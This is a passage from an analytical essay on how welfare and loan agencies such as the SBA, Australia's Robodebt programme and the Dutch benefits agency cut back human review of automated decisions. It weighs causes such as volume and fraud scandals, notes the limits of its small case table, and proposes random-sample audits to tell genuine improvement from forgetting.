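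SBA's experience suggests that volume explains more than any of these factors. In August 2020, the agency tightened both its disaster loan program and PPP through internal instructions. Review lasted for disaster loans, where approvals fell from about 800,000 a month before the change to an average of roughly 33,000 a month afterwards, so staff could look at every application. In PPP, the software flagged about 2 million loans at once, and SBA had 90 days to pay after each lender's decision. The programs also differed in other ways, such as the lenders' lobbying over PPP, so volume may not be the whole explanation. But the comparison suggests that the 21 months of disaster loan review are weak evidence of how SBA would behave in another emergency.

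Governments can also introduce new automation through a different program. The Australian welfare agency automated one kind of payment cancellation in 2018, while people were still protesting about Robodebt. The health department followed with aged care in 2025, and the disability scheme may be next. The Dutch agency abandoned its risk model in 2020 but was regularly using a new selection tool for rent benefit by mid-2025, though under stricter rules. Robodebt's averaging has not returned, but an inquiry into that program alone would miss that human judgement now plays a smaller role across the Australian government than it did when the Royal Commission reported.

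### From wrongful payments to wrongful action

Some of the harshest automation followed scandals about money going to the wrong people. In the Netherlands, the Bulgarian fraud affair came before the risk model and a decade of ruinous debts. In California, fraud against a federal benefit led to the January 2021 freeze, which also stopped payments to hundreds of thousands of genuine claimants. The SBA's August 2020 instructions, written after warnings about duplicate loans, made it harder for some honest applicants to borrow.

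An agency's accounts help explain the pattern. Suppose an agency holds 100 flagged claims worth $5,000 each, and 10 are fraudulent. Its books show a saving of $50,000. Paying the 90 honest claimants two months late costs the agency almost nothing, though some of them may have fallen behind on rent. If the agency holds the claims long enough, some honest claimants give up, and their abandoned claims look like more fraud prevented.

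Political incentives work in the same direction, because a gang that steals benefits attracts more attention at a hearing than 90 delayed payments do. The procurement reforms in Patashnik's book tried to make officials care more about value and less about avoiding fraud and favouritism, but he concluded that elected officials still had an incentive to concentrate on scandal.

Polidoro describes a related swing in drug companies, between launching a product only after someone proves it safe and launching it unless someone proves it unsafe. Holding back is the cautious choice for a drug company, but not necessarily for a benefits agency, where withholding a payment may itself be the error.

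Not every case follows this sequence. Robodebt began as a way to save money, and Michigan's agency wanted to automate as much as it could. The Dutch fraud affair is a weaker example than it seems, because the agency had probably begun planning its model before the news broke.

Michigan will be a good test over the next few years. Auditors have criticized the agency for letting pandemic fraud go unpunished, and its new computer system can search other databases. California froze payments under these conditions. A rise in the share of fraud findings overturned on appeal will mean that the 2016 act failed to withstand the pressure. If the share stays low, the act will have passed a harder test than any other change in the table has faced.

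### Limits of the sample

All these cases became public because something went badly wrong, so the table has no comparison group. The drug study had one because it covered all 146 firms, including the 98 that had no serious error. The table is also small. It contains 12 changes at nine organizations, and four of the 12 concern the Australian government. That is too few to separate five explanations that often occur together.

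The table also leaves out reversals that got no publicity. A city housing office might notice a rise in complaints, hire three reviewers and let them go two years later without any news coverage. These omissions could make reversals look either more or less lasting than they are. Scandals bring lawsuits, inquiries and money, so the reversals in the table may have lasted longer than most. But auditors and journalists also return to organizations that have failed before, so they are more likely to notice if human review fades there.

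Few organizations publish how many cases get human review. The SBA's count of hand-reviewed PPP loans is unusually precise. The Dutch agency gives a figure for 2025 but no comparable one from before the scandal, and the companies disclose even less.

Four of the changes date from July 2024 or later. Seventeen years passed between NASA's Challenger and Columbia disasters, so 2026 is too early to know whether Klarna or the Australian employment department has learned anything lasting.

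### Telling improvement from forgetting

A narrower review band can also be a sign of improvement. An agency that gets accurate pay records every fortnight needs fewer people to check for discrepancies. Polidoro warns that a period without serious errors doesn't justify relaxing, and he is right that it can lead to complacency. But it is also some evidence that the risk has fallen, and an organization that ignored that evidence would keep paying for reviews that find nothing.

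The most useful evidence would come from the cases that have just dropped out of review. In an invented example, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year cuts the share it reviews from 20% to 10%, so about 10,000 decisions that a person would once have seen now go out automatically. Staff recheck a random sample of 600 of these against outside records, such as payslips.

Suppose review is worth its cost when the error rate is above 1%, as in the first section's example with weaker reviewers. Thirty errors in the sample of 600 would be a rate of 5%, and the agency would be saving money at its claimants' expense. Three errors would be a rate of 0.5%, and the cut would probably be justified, although with so few errors the true rate could still be a little above 1%. If the sample contained no errors, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%.

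The agency would need to count wrongful payments and wrongful actions separately, since a single error rate could stay flat while one rose and the other fell. It should also record when and why it narrowed the band. If the cut followed a new source of data, and errors in the dropped cases were rare, the system had probably improved. If it followed a hiring freeze or a growing queue, with no change in the software, staff shortages are the more likely reason. The agency would also have to measure the error rates again every year or two, because a system that was accurate when the agency cut its reviewers can become less accurate as jobs, family arrangements and fraud change.

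The Dutch agency is well placed to try this because it already bases its supervision on random samples. It could take a few hundred childcare awards that no employee handled and compare them with the nurseries' invoices and the parents' bank records.
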